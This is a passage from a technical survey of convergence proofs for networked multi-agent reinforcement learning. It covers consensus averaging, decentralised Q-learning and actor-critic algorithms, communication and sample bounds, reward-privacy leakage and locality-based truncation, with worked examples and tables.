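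Of the protocols for which the two papers prove quasi-polynomial bounds, only one allows every agent's observations to arrive several steps late, as they do in a relay network. In that protocol no agent's action affects the state, so it would suit sensors that track the weather but not routers whose packets fill one another's queues.

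## Convergence proofs for agents that average estimates with their neighbours

The best-known convergence proofs for learning over a communication graph assume that every agent sees the global state, which removes the partial observability that makes Dec-POMDPs so hard. Agents don't see each other's rewards, but the team's goal is to maximise the average of all of them. To make up for this missing information, the agents repeat a *consensus step*, in which each agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates.

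### Three agents in a line

Suppose three agents in a line hold the numbers 3, 0 and 0 and must compute the average, which is 1. Agents 1 and 3 can exchange messages only with agent 2. In each round, an agent gives each neighbour's number a weight of 1/3 and its own number the remaining weight, which is 2/3 for the end agents and 1/3 for agent 2.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
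| Start | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.56 |

After the first round, each end agent's estimate is 1 away from the average, and every further round multiplies that distance by 2/3. After ten more rounds, the distance is below 0.02.

The factor of 2/3 comes from the matrix of weights:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

The averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1, 2/3 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The eigenvalue 2/3 corresponds to the pattern (1, 0, −1), with one end too high and the other too low, which is the disagreement that remains after round 1. The *spectral gap* is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue magnitude, which is 1/3 here, and a larger gap means faster agreement.

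Each row of $W$ sums to 1, so agents that agree keep agreeing. Each column also sums to 1, so the total stays at 3. A matrix with both properties is *doubly stochastic*. If only the rows sum to 1, the agents still reach agreement, but usually not on the true average. For example, if each agent took the plain average of its own number and its neighbours', all three would settle on 0.86, because agent 2's number would count for 3/7 of the result and the others for 2/7 each. A team that learned this way would favour the rewards of well-connected agents.

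The gap shrinks quickly as a line gets longer. For $n$ agents it is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\cos(\pi/n))$, or about $3.3/n^2$, so a line twice as long needs four times as many rounds. Here is how 100 agents compare on different graphs:

| Graph of 100 agents | Edge weight | Spectral gap | Rounds to cut disagreement to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 1/100 | 1 | 1 (removes it entirely) |
| 10-by-10 grid | 1/5 | 0.02 | 50 |
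| Star | 1/100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Ring | 1/3 | 0.0013 | 760 |
| Line | 1/3 | 0.00033 | 3,000 |

The star does surprisingly badly given that any two agents are at most two hops apart. Its hub has 99 neighbours and can give each of them a weight of only 1/100, and to keep the columns summing to 1 they must give the hub's number the same small weight. On the line, forwarding the raw numbers would be much faster than averaging. Every agent would receive all of them within 99 rounds, with at most two numbers in any message. But averaging works on any connected graph, even one with loops, without agents having to keep track of whose numbers they have already counted.

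### Averaging while learning

Learners must keep averaging because new rewards keep arriving. Suppose the three agents in the line receive rewards of 3, 0 and 0 at every step. Each agent first moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards its own reward and then takes a consensus step. The estimates settle at 1.25, 1 and 0.75, where the averaging exactly cancels the change caused by the new rewards. If the agents move only a hundredth of the way, the estimates settle at 1.03, 1 and 0.97. The disagreement is roughly proportional to this fraction, called the step size, so agents can reach full agreement by shrinking their step sizes towards zero.

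Kar, Moura and Poor (2012) built a version of Q-learning on this idea in *QD-Learning*. In their model, a remote controller picks all the actions, and every agent sees the global state and the action. Each agent $i$ privately observes its own cost $c^i$, and they all try to learn which actions minimise their average cost in the long run. For example, the agents could be temperature sensors spread around a building with one thermostat.

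Each agent keeps a full table of estimates. When the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the next state is $s'$, agent $i$ updates one entry:

$$Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow Q^i(s,a) + \alpha_k\big[c^i + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^i(s',a') - Q^i(s,a)\big] - b_k \sum_{j}\big[Q^i(s,a) - Q^j(s,a)\big]$$

The first bracket is ordinary Q-learning on the agent's own cost. The sum runs over the agent's current neighbours and pulls its estimate towards theirs. Both weights shrink with $k$, the number of times this state and action have occurred together, but the learning weight $\alpha_k$ shrinks faster than the averaging weight $b_k$. In the paper's simulation $\alpha_k$ falls as $1/k$ and $b_k$ as $1/k^{0.2}$, so after 1,000 visits the ratio of $b_k$ to $\alpha_k$ has grown about 250-fold. The agents therefore eventually average much faster than they learn, and each behaves almost as if it saw the average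 cost directly.

Kar and colleagues prove that every agent's table converges to the optimal table with probability one if every state-action pair keeps recurring. Links may fail at random, and the graph need not be connected at any single moment, as long as it is connected on average. Failures must be independent from one step to the next, and messages that get through must arrive without noise or rounding.

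A simulation used 40 agents on a circle, with two states, two actions and links that failed half the time. The agents' tables converged at a rate "reasonably close" to that of centralised Q-learning. Each table had only four entries, so the simulation mainly illustrates the theorem.

The guarantee is strong because only the learning is decentralised, and one controller acts. If each agent picks its own action, the table needs a column for every joint action. Twenty agents with two actions each have about 1.05 million joint actions, so with 20 states every agent would store about 21 million entries.

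### Private rewards, public everything else

The 2018 algorithms of Zhang and colleagues let agents choose their own actions and replace the table with a function that has few parameters. Their *networked multi-agent Markov decision process* is a Markov game with a communication graph $\mathcal{G}_t$ that may change at every step:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, P, \{R^i\}, \{\mathcal{G}_t\})$$

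There is no discount factor, because the agents maximise $J$, the long-run average per step of the mean of their rewards.

Only the rewards are private in the setting the paper calls fully decentralised. Every agent sees the global state and the joint action. An agent can therefore immediately see the position and action of the most distant agent, even though the network may be too sparse to pass a reward between them quickly. This assumption removes most of the difficulty of decentralised control. Agents that all see the state need no beliefs about one another's observations, and planning drops from NEXP-complete to P-complete. Seeing the joint action also removes part of the non-stationarity, since the probability of the next state given the current state and everyone's actions never changes.

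### A gradient that each agent can compute

The joint policy is a product policy, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each agent. Agent $i$'s policy parameters $\psi^i$ appear in only one of these terms. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that

$$\nabla_{\psi^i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[A^i(s,a)\,\nabla_{\psi^i}\log \pi^i(a_i\mid s)\big]$$

where $A^i$ is the *local advantage*:

$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b,a_{-i})$$

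$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total amount by which the team's mean reward exceeds $J$ after joint action $a$ in state $s$. The sum is the average value of $Q$ if agent $i$ redrew its action while the others kept theirs.

For example, two routers can each use a central link or an edge link, and the second has chosen the edge. If $Q$ is 10 when the first router uses the centre and 6 when it uses the edge, and it picks the centre 25% of the time, the sum of $Q$ weighted by these probabilities is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. The centre has a local advantage of +3 and the edge of −1, so the first router should use the centre more often. Subtracting the sum removes the effect of the other router's choice. It doesn't bias the gradient, because the sum doesn't depend on the first router's own action.

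Agent $i$ knows its own policy, so the only thing missing is $Q$, which depends on everyone's rewards.

### The two algorithms, line by line

In the first algorithm each agent has a critic $Q(s,a;\omega^i)$ with parameters $\omega^i$, and a running average $\mu^i$ of its own rewards. The critic learns with step size $\alpha$ and the actor with step size $\beta$. After the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$, each does the following:

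1. It observes the next state $s'$ and its own reward $r^i$, and moves $\mu^i$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r^i$.
2. It draws its next action from its policy and observes everyone's next actions, $a'$.
3. It computes a temporal-difference error from its own reward, using the value of $\mu^i$ from before step 1: $\delta^i = r^i - \mu^i + Q(s',a';\omega^i) - Q(s,a;\omega^i)$.
4. It updates its critic to a provisional value, $\tilde\omega^i = \omega^i + \alpha\,\delta^i\,\nabla_\omega Q(s,a;\omega^i)$.
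5. It computes its local advantage from its critic and updates its actor, $\psi^i \leftarrow \psi^i + \beta A^i \nabla \log\pi^i(a_i\mid s)$.
6. It sends $\tilde\omega^i$ to its neighbours, receives theirs, and takes a consensus step, $\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde\omega^j$, where $c_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$.

In step 4, each agent trains its critic on its own reward instead of the team's. The averaging in step 6 corrects for this. If all agents start a step with the same $\omega$, their errors $\delta^i$ differ only in $r^i - \mu^i$, and the average of their updates is exactly the update that a central learner with access to the mean reward would make.

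The second algorithm has a critic $V(s;v^i)$ for states only, so an agent doesn't have to wait for everyone's next action before updating. The actor now needs a temporal-difference error for the whole team, and the agent's own reward can't supply it. The agents therefore also learn a model $\bar R(s,a;\lambda^i)$ that predicts the mean reward. Each agent fits the model to its own rewards and averages the parameters with its neighbours. The actor then uses

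$$\bar R(s,a;\lambda^i) - \mu^i + V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i)$$

in place of the local advantage. Each message contains $\mu^i$, $\lambda^i$ and $v^i$. In the first set of simulations that made 16 numbers, against 10 for the first algorithm. The reward model still takes the joint action as an input, so the agents still have to observe one another's actions.

### Which weights and which links

Zhang and colleagues allow the averaging weights to be random and to change at every step, under four conditions:

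- Each agent's weights sum to 1 at every step, the columns of the weight matrix sum to 1 on average, and no positive weight falls below some fixed minimum.
- Agents that share no link at that step give each other a weight of zero.
- A round of averaging shrinks the expected squared disagreement by at least a fixed factor. For common schemes in which random neighbours exchange estimates, this holds exactly when the underlying graph is connected.
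- Given the past, the weights are independent of the next rewards. A burst of interference that both lowers rewards and destroys messages would violate this.

The agents can choose suitable weights without a coordinator. Under the *Metropolis* rule, the weight of a link is 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts. This rule gives the 1/3 in the line of three agents.

The first condition determines which lost messages are harmless. If a link fails in both directions, each agent puts the weight meant for the other's number back on its own, and the total doesn't change. But if agent 2 receives agent 1's message and agent 1 receives nothing, agents that start with 3, 0 and 0 end up with 3, 1 and 0, so the total rises from 3 to 4. As long as messages are lost equally often in both directions, these errors cancel out on average, and the shrinking step sizes damp the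 rest.

A link that only works in one direction is much worse. If agent 1 never receives messages from agent 2, its estimate stays at 3 and the other two agents' estimates rise to 3. A team that learned over this graph would maximise agent 1's reward alone, and an agent that deliberately ignored its neighbours would have the same effect. The algorithms also combine messages in the same time step that neighbours send them, so the proofs don't cover delayed messages.

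### What converges, and to what

The critic has to estimate the value of policies that keep changing, so the proof uses two time scales. Both step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, and the actor's shrinks faster than the critic's. In the paper's simulation with linear critics, the critic's step size at time $t$ is $1/t^{0.65}$ and the actor's is $1/t^{0.85}$. After a million steps, the actor's step size is about a sixteenth of the critic's, and this ratio keeps falling. The policies are then nearly fixed relative to the critic's updates.

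The proof first holds the policies fixed and shows that the agents' disagreement shrinks at least in proportion to the critic's step size, as in the three-agent example. It then shows that the average of the critics follows the path of a central learner that observes the mean reward. Finally, it lets the policies change and shows that they follow the gradient that the converged critics supply.

Suppose each critic is linear, meaning $Q(s,a;\omega) = \omega^\top\phi(s,a)$ for a fixed list of linearly independent features $\phi$. Then, for any fixed joint policy, all the agents' critic parameters converge with probability one to the values that centralised temporal-difference learning would reach. There is no such theorem for neural networks, because temporal-difference learning with nonlinear functions can fail to converge even for a single agent.

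The guarantee for the actors is weaker. Their policies converge to a point where the estimated gradient is zero, but the estimate is biased if the linear critic can't represent $Q$ exactly. If the critic's error is small, this point is close to a stationary point of $J$, which may be a poor policy. Suppose two agents earn 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 otherwise, and each starts by going right 30% of the time. Going right then earns an agent 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average and going left earns 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so both learn to go left and earn 1 instead of 2. Communicating rewards perfectly wouldn't help, because both agents already know them.

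Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithms in two simulations. In the first, 20 agents with two actions each moved among 20 states with random transition probabilities. About a fifth of all possible links between agents were present at any step, and they changed constantly. Both algorithms reached the same average reward as centralised versions, though their value estimates converged more slowly. The test was fairly easy because the simulation drew each agent's mean reward for each state and joint action at random between 0 and 4. The average of 20 such draws nearly always lies between 1.5 and 2.5, so a bad learner could not have fallen far behind.

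The second was a navigation task with neural networks. Ten agents moved around a square, each towards its own landmark, and lost reward if they collided. The experimenters altered the standard task so that every agent could see all positions. Over 200 episodes, both algorithms did nearly as well as their centralised counterparts but learned slightly more slowly. The version with state values tended to do better and vary less.

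### Can a neighbour work out a private reward?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their algorithms protect privacy because agents never send their rewards or policies. They write that the learned reward model "can not recover the individual reward function of others". This is true of the model that all agents end up with, since it contains only an average, but a neighbour also sees every message sent before the agents reach that model.

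Go back to the line of three agents with a step size of 0.1, where the estimates settled at 1.25, 1 and 0.75. Suppose these are the running averages $\mu^i$ that agents exchange in the second algorithm. Before each consensus step agent 1 sends agent 2 the number 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.425. Agent 2 already knows that agent 1 held 1.25, because agent 1 computed it from two numbers that agent 2 has seen: agent 1's last message and agent 2's own. So agent 2 can solve for the reward:

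$$\frac{1.425 - 0.9\times 1.25}{0.1} = 3$$

Because it can do this at every step and also sees the state and the joint action, it can gradually compile agent 1's reward function.

The first algorithm leaks almost as much. With a linear critic, subtracting agent 1's old parameters from its message leaves $\alpha\,\delta^1\phi(s,a)$, and agent 2 knows every term except $\delta^1$. It can therefore recover every reward up to a single constant, the starting value of $\mu^1$. The attack works whenever the eavesdropper receives the messages of all the victim's neighbours, as it does when the victim is at the end of a line or when every pair of agents is linked. An agent's rewards are harder to recover if it has neighbours the eavesdropper can't hear. Anyone who sees the state and the actions can also estimate each agent's policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state.

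In *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) protect each agent's reward by multiplying it by $1 + e$, where $e$ is random noise with mean zero. The agents then average these noisy rewards. A larger variance hides the rewards better, and larger batches of samples make up for the lost accuracy. But a reward of zero remains zero, and a neighbour who sees the same state and action many times can average the noise away. The critic update still uses the raw rewards, so the subtraction attack on the critic's parameters reveals weighted sums of an agent's rewards over each batch.

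### How many samples and how many rounds

The 2018 theorems describe what happens after infinitely many steps. Later papers bound the effort needed for a given accuracy. Chen and colleagues ask for a joint policy at which the expected squared length of the gradient is at most $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants, they prove that

$$\epsilon^{-2}\ln(1/\epsilon)\ \text{samples}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon^{-1}\ln(1/\epsilon)\ \text{rounds of communication}$$

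are enough, provided that $\epsilon$ is not smaller than the error of the linear critic allows. The sample bound matches the best known one for a centralised actor-critic. An $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many samples but only about ten times as many rounds.

The agents need fewer communication rounds because they collect a batch of about $1/\epsilon$ samples before each update and then communicate about the whole batch. When they average rewards, however, each message has to contain one number per sample, so the amount of data they send still grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2}$.

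The graph is missing from these formulas because the constants absorb it. In the full bound, the averaging of rewards contributes an error proportional to $\sigma^{2T'}$, where $T'$ is the number of averaging rounds per policy update and $\sigma$ is the second-largest singular value of the weight matrix. For symmetric weights, $\sigma$ is one minus the spectral gap. For $M$ agents the theorem also requires

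$$T' \ge \frac{\ln M}{2\ln(1/\sigma)}$$

Three agents in a line need two rounds of communication per update to satisfy this condition. A hundred agents in a line need about 7,000, while a hundred agents that are all linked to each other need one. The theorem can therefore require several thousand times more communication in one network than in another with the same main bound.

### Fewer or smaller messages

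Agents can also save messages by skipping communication rounds. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, Luo and Li (2022) let each agent make several local updates between consensus steps. They also drop the separate time scales and shrink the actor's and critic's step sizes at the same rate, which is closer to practice. The algorithm still needs only about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. Over $K$ steps, the agents can wait up to about $K^{1/4}$ steps between rounds without worsening the order of the bound. For a million steps, that is a wait of about 32 steps, which would cut the number of rounds from a million to about 32,000.

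The time to reach agreement grows in proportion to the wait between averaging rounds. If the line of 100 agents averages only every 32nd step, its 3,000 rounds take nearly 100,000 steps. Luo and Li's bound on disagreement accordingly includes the second-largest singular value raised to the number of steps divided by the waiting time.

Agents can also average their rewards instead of their critics. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for wireless devices that share one channel. Each device waits until the channel is idle and then decides whether to transmit. If two transmit at once, both lose their packets. The devices exchange only their local rewards. If they all start with the same critic, observe the same states and use the same mean reward, they compute identical updates, so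 they don't need to average their critics.

How much this saves depends on the critic. In the navigation task above, a state-value network with 40 inputs and 24 hidden units has about 1,000 parameters, and an agent would send all of them at every step. A reward is only one number, but ten agents in a line would need about 140 rounds to bring their disagreement about it down to 1%. They would therefore send far fewer numbers in total, but many more messages, which suits a network with little bandwidth and short delays. Rewards would no longer be private, because each agent's first message in an exchange is its reward.

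Oh and colleagues prove finite-time convergence rates for both the actor and the critic. In simulations, their algorithm significantly improved network performance over the baselines.

### Neural networks and "global optimality"

*Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to neural-network critics and to a stronger goal, a joint policy whose reward is close to the best possible. Each agent makes many local critic updates, then the agents average their network parameters over several rounds. They average their temporal-difference errors in the same way for the actor's update.

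Averaging the parameters of neural networks is risky, because the result may not behave like any of the originals. For example, two small networks can both compute $|x|$ by adding the outputs of two hidden units. In one network the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative inputs, and in the other the roles are swapped. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input. The algorithm reduces this risk by starting all agents from the same random weights and keeping each agent's weights within a fixed distance of that starting point. The proof compares the averaged network with an imaginary central one that starts from the same weights and learns from the mean reward.

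The theorem bounds the expected shortfall from the best reward by $\epsilon$ plus two error terms that more training doesn't remove. The first comes from the critic network's limited ability to represent $Q$. The second comes from representing the advantage of a joint action as a sum of contributions, one from each agent, and it can be large for teams that must coordinate.

The two agents in the earlier example earn 2 if both go right and 1 if both go left. If each goes right with probability 1/3, either direction earns an agent 2/3 on average, so the gradient is zero. The team earns 2/3 although it could earn 2. The proof relies on an inequality that bounds the shortfall at every joint policy by the size of the gradient plus this error term, so the error term here must be at least 4/3. "Global optimality" is therefore a weak guarantee in problems where agents can get stuck in a bad convention.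 Chen and colleagues have a similar result for natural actor-critic, a variant of the method, with a similar error term. Both proofs also require that policies never come close to choosing one action with certainty.

The 2025 bound is loose in how it depends on the graph. Its averaging error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta^{N-1}$ per round, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\eta$ is the smallest positive weight. For ten agents in a line with weights of 1/3, that factor is 1 − 1/19,683. At that rate, cutting the disagreement to 37% of its initial value would take about 20,000 rounds, while the spectral gap shows that 30 are enough. The number of rounds the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the headline figure for communication leaves out this dependence.

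Leaving out logarithms and the effect of the graph, the guarantees compare as follows:

| | What the agents reach | Samples | Communication rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2018) | Near a stationary point, eventually | No bound | One per step |
| Chen and colleagues | Squared gradient at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-1}$ |
| Luo and Li | Squared gradient at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ at best |
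| Zhang, Oh and colleagues | Reward within $\epsilon$ of the best, plus error terms | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-1}$ |

The first three rows also have error terms for critics that can't represent the true values.

### The state that everyone must see

Later work has relaxed the assumption that agents observe the joint action. In the algorithms of Chen and colleagues, an agent needs to know only the global state and its own actions and rewards. One version of Luo and Li's algorithm has the same property. It replaces the reward model, which requires the joint action, with repeated averaging of noisy rewards, so the agents must communicate at every step.

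The global state has proved harder to give up. Zhang, Oh and colleagues, whose algorithm needs both the state and the joint action, argue that this requirement isn't always restrictive, because wireless devices on a shared channel can hear who is transmitting, and drones or vehicles may be able to see one another. Hearing a transmission reveals an action, but in the wireless model of Oh and colleagues the state also includes the number of packets waiting in every device's buffer, which no device can learn by listening to the channel. DNA-MARL, in which agents with partial observations average their estimates, doesn't need the global state, but the evidence for it is experimental.

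Agents could send one another the missing parts of the state, but on a line of 100 agents a report from one end takes 99 steps to reach the other, and by then the state has changed. Whether this delay matters depends on how strongly agents that far away affect an agent's rewards.

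## Proofs that distant agents can be ignored

On many networks, physical effects travel no faster than messages. In road traffic, for example, a junction across the city can't lengthen a queue here until every road in between has filled up. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses this observation to prove that if later rewards count for less, an agent can leave distant agents out of its calculations with little loss of accuracy, so it no longer needs the global state.

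### One hop per step

In their model each agent $i$ has its own state $s_i$, such as the queue at one junction, and the global state is the list of all of these. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours on the interaction graph, a set written $N_i$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P_i(s_i'\mid s_{N_i},a_i)$$

Each agent's reward $r_i$ depends on its own state and action. The team maximises the discounted total of the agents' average reward. Each agent follows a *localised policy*, which depends only on its own state. Qu and colleagues apply the model to wireless users who share access points, to epidemics and to traffic signals. With a small change of notation, the model also covers cases where neighbours' actions affect an agent's next state and reward.

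Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s own rewards. The *exponential decay property* holds if there are constants $c$ and $\rho<1$ such that, for every localised policy and every $k$,

$$|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')|\le c\,\rho^{k+1}$$

whenever $(s,a)$ and $(s',a')$ agree on everything within $k$ hops of agent $i$.

To see why discounting guarantees this, imagine two copies of a network that start out identical within $k$ hops of agent $i$ and different beyond. After one step, agents up to $k-1$ hops away still have the same probabilities in both copies, because all their neighbours started out the same. After two steps this is true up to $k-2$ hops away. Agent $i$ itself can't notice a difference before step $k+1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, everything it gains or loses from then on adds up to at most

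$$\bar r\gamma^{k+1}+\bar r\gamma^{k+2}+\dots=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

The property therefore always holds for discounted rewards, with $c=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho=\gamma$, however strongly neighbours affect one another.

Some networks reach this bound exactly, so any better bound needs further assumptions about the network. One example is a long line of agents whose states are 0 or 1. At each step, every agent copies the state of the agent to its left, the leftmost agent keeps its own, and each agent's reward equals its state. If every agent more than $k$ hops to the left of agent $i$ starts at 1 instead of 0, agent $i$ earns 1 more at every step from $k+1$ onwards.

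### Truncated critics and gradients

With 100 agents, two states and two actions each, a full table for $Q_i$ has about $10^{60}$ entries. A *truncated Q-function* $\hat Q_i$ takes as inputs only the states and actions of agents within $k$ hops of agent $i$. Its value is a weighted average of $Q_i$ over the possible states and actions of the more distant agents. By the decay property, the values being averaged differ from one another by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, so $\hat Q_i$ is within $c\rho^{k+1}$ of $Q_i$, whatever the weights. This is useful because a learner can't choose the weights, which depend on the distant states that occur while it learns.

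To improve its policy $\pi^i$, agent $i$ also has to know how its actions affect other agents' rewards. The *truncated policy gradient* adds up the truncated Q-functions of agents within $k$ hops, a set written $N_i^k$:

$$\hat h_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\psi^i}\log\pi^i(a_i\mid s_i)\;\frac1n\sum_{j\in N_i^k}\hat Q_j\Big]$$

where $\psi^i$ are the policy's parameters and $n$ is the number of agents. Leaving more distant agents out of the sum adds no error. Their truncated Q-functions don't include agent $i$'s action, and terms that don't depend on an agent's own action average out of its gradient. The remaining error is at most $cL_i\rho^{k+1}/(1-\gamma)$, where $L_i$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla\log\pi^i$.

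### Scalable Actor Critic

Qu and colleagues build their algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, from these two approximations. It runs in episodes:

1. All agents hold their policies constant for $T$ steps. Each starts with a table of zeros, with one entry for each combination of states and actions within $k$ hops.
2. At every step each agent acts on its own state, receives its own reward, and collects the current states and actions of everyone within $k$ hops.
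3. It updates one entry of its table by temporal-difference learning, treating its $k$-hop neighbourhood as if it were the whole world.
4. At the end of the episode it adds up the table values of all agents within $k$ hops, step by step, and uses them to estimate its truncated gradient.
5. It adjusts its policy along this gradient, with a step size that shrinks as the episodes go by.

The agents need no messages after training. With $k=0$ they need none during training either, and the algorithm reduces to independent learning. With $k\ge2$ they need data from agents that aren't direct neighbours, which Qu and colleagues concede may be unrealistic in some applications. Hops are counted on the interaction graph, so two rooms that share a wall have to exchange data even if no cable connects them. Relay delays do less harm here than to agents that need remote data to act, because policies stay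 constant within an episode and an agent can log its own data and make the updates when the rest arrives.

Over many episodes, the average squared length of the gradient falls to a level proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. The algorithm therefore finds an approximate stationary point among localised policies, but this may still be a poor joint policy.

An episode must be long enough for the agents to visit every combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. With $S$ states and $A$ actions per agent, and $f(k)$ agents in the largest $k$-hop neighbourhood, the number of steps required grows roughly as $(SA)^{f(k)}$. On a line, $f(k)$ is $2k+1$, however long the line is. On a star with $n$ agents, every agent is within one hop of the hub, so $f(1)=n$ and truncation excludes no agents from the hub's neighbourhood.

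### How many hops are enough?

If rewards go up to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, $Q_i$ can be as large as 10, and the bound on the truncation error is $10\times0.9^{k+1}$. This bound first drops below 0.1 at $k=43$ hops. With a decay rate of 0.5 and a constant of 2, which are possible under the weak-coupling condition below, four hops would be enough. The table sizes assume two states and two actions per agent.

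| Hops $k$ | Error bound, $10\times0.9^{k+1}$ | Error bound, $2\times0.5^{k+1}$ | Table entries, line of 100 agents | Table entries, 10-by-10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.25 | 1,024 | 67 million |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.06 | 262,144 | $5\times10^{24}$ |
| 43 | 0.1 | $10^{-13}$ | $2\times10^{52}$ | $2\times10^{60}$ |

Agents on the 10-by-10 grid are at most 18 hops apart, so a 43-hop neighbourhood covers the whole grid. Even at 17 hops, the guaranteed error is still 1.5. At this discount factor, the theorem's bound is too loose to justify ignoring any agent on the grid, or on any other graph with a small diameter. Faster decay allows smaller neighbourhoods, but even the four-hop neighbourhood of a central agent contains 41 agents, far too many for a table. A neural network could replace the table, but the proof would no longer apply.

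The guarantee for the whole algorithm is looser still, because its error term contains $1/(1-\gamma)^5$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the agents' combined gradient bound set to 1, that term falls below 0.1 only at $k=176$. The theorem does establish that on a long line or a sparse network with a large diameter, adding agents at the far end doesn't make learning harder for those at the near end.

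### Average rewards need weak coupling

Operators of communication networks usually care about long-run throughput, so discounting it makes little sense. But the argument above fails without a discount. In the copying line, if the leftmost agent draws a new random state at every step, changing its current state changes the reward of the agent 100 hops away exactly 100 steps later. A discount factor of 0.9 shrinks that change from 1 to 0.00003, but without discounting it stays 1 at any distance.

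*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that this version of the model can encode NP-hard problems such as graph colouring, so the decay property can't hold in general. It does hold if the agents affect one another weakly enough. For example, if each agent in the copying line copies its neighbour only half the time and otherwise picks a random state, the influence halves with every hop.

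For the general condition, let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change in the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state that a change in agent $j$'s current state can cause. The unit is *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For $C_{ii}$, agent $i$'s own action may change as well. If

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\le\rho<1\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

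then the decay property holds with rate $\rho$ and constant $\bar r/(1-\rho)$. In the half-copying line every sum is at most 0.5, which gives the bound of $2\times0.5^{k+1}$ and the four hops in the example above.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because it also counts how much an agent's next state depends on its own current state. Suppose at most ten cars can enter or leave a road in one step. A road with 30 cars and an empty road can't hold the same number of cars one step later, so $C_{ii}=1$ and the condition fails even without any influence from neighbours. It also fails if an agent can choose its own next state with certainty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so influence may still fade with distance in such systems. Qu, Lin and colleagues report that exponential decay holds with high probability in randomly generated problems.

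### Cautious policies weaken the coupling

The coefficients $C_{ij}$ allow for the worst action an agent could take, even if its policy never takes it. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, separate the environment's contribution from the policy's. They measure three effects:

- $E^s$ is how much one agent's state changes another's next state when all actions stay the same.
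- $E^a$ is how much one agent's action changes another's next state when all current states stay the same.
- $\Pi$ is how much one agent's state changes another's choice of action, or its own.

They prove that the influence of one agent's state on another's next state is never more than the corresponding entry of

$$H=E^s+E^a\,\Pi$$

In one paper's two-agent example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action, and agent 1's next state depends on nothing. A worst-case test gives the strongest possible coupling. But if agent 1 picks action 1 with probability 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other, its state barely affects its action, so the influence of that state on agent 2's next state is at most 0.1.

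Chakraborty and colleagues also replace the row-sum condition with a weaker one, that the largest eigenvalue magnitude of $H$ is below 1. They illustrate the difference with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row sums to 1.2, so the older condition fails. Both eigenvalues are 0.6, however, because agent 1 affects agent 2 but agent 2 does not affect agent 1, so influence can't build up through feedback. The estimate that the truncation error is below 0.01 at $k=10$ relies on $0.6^{11}$ being about 0.004, but it leaves out the constants. If each agent's state can change the reward by up to 1, the omitted terms add up to 0.12, and getting below 0.01 takes $k=16$. With only two agents, no agent is ten hops away, so $k$ here counts steps of influence rather than distance.

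A designer can reduce $\Pi$ by making policies more random. A *softmax* policy gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. If a change of state changes the scores by at most $L$, it changes the action probabilities by at most $L/(2\tau)$. With $L=1$, a temperature of 5 limits this change to 0.1, while a temperature of 0.5 gives no useful limit. But policies with a high temperature are close to random choice, so increasing locality this way reduces reward. Temperature also has no effect on $E^s$. Because the road's next state depends on its current state, $E^s$ has a diagonal entry of 1, which keeps the largest eigenvalue at 1 or more at any temperature.

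With discounted rewards, the two sources of decay multiply. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues need about 7 hops for an error of 0.01, compared with 458 if only discounting is counted. Including constants would roughly double the larger figure. Their method for improving policies is still theoretical because it relies on a truncated value function that agents generally can't compute from local data.

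### Links that change at random

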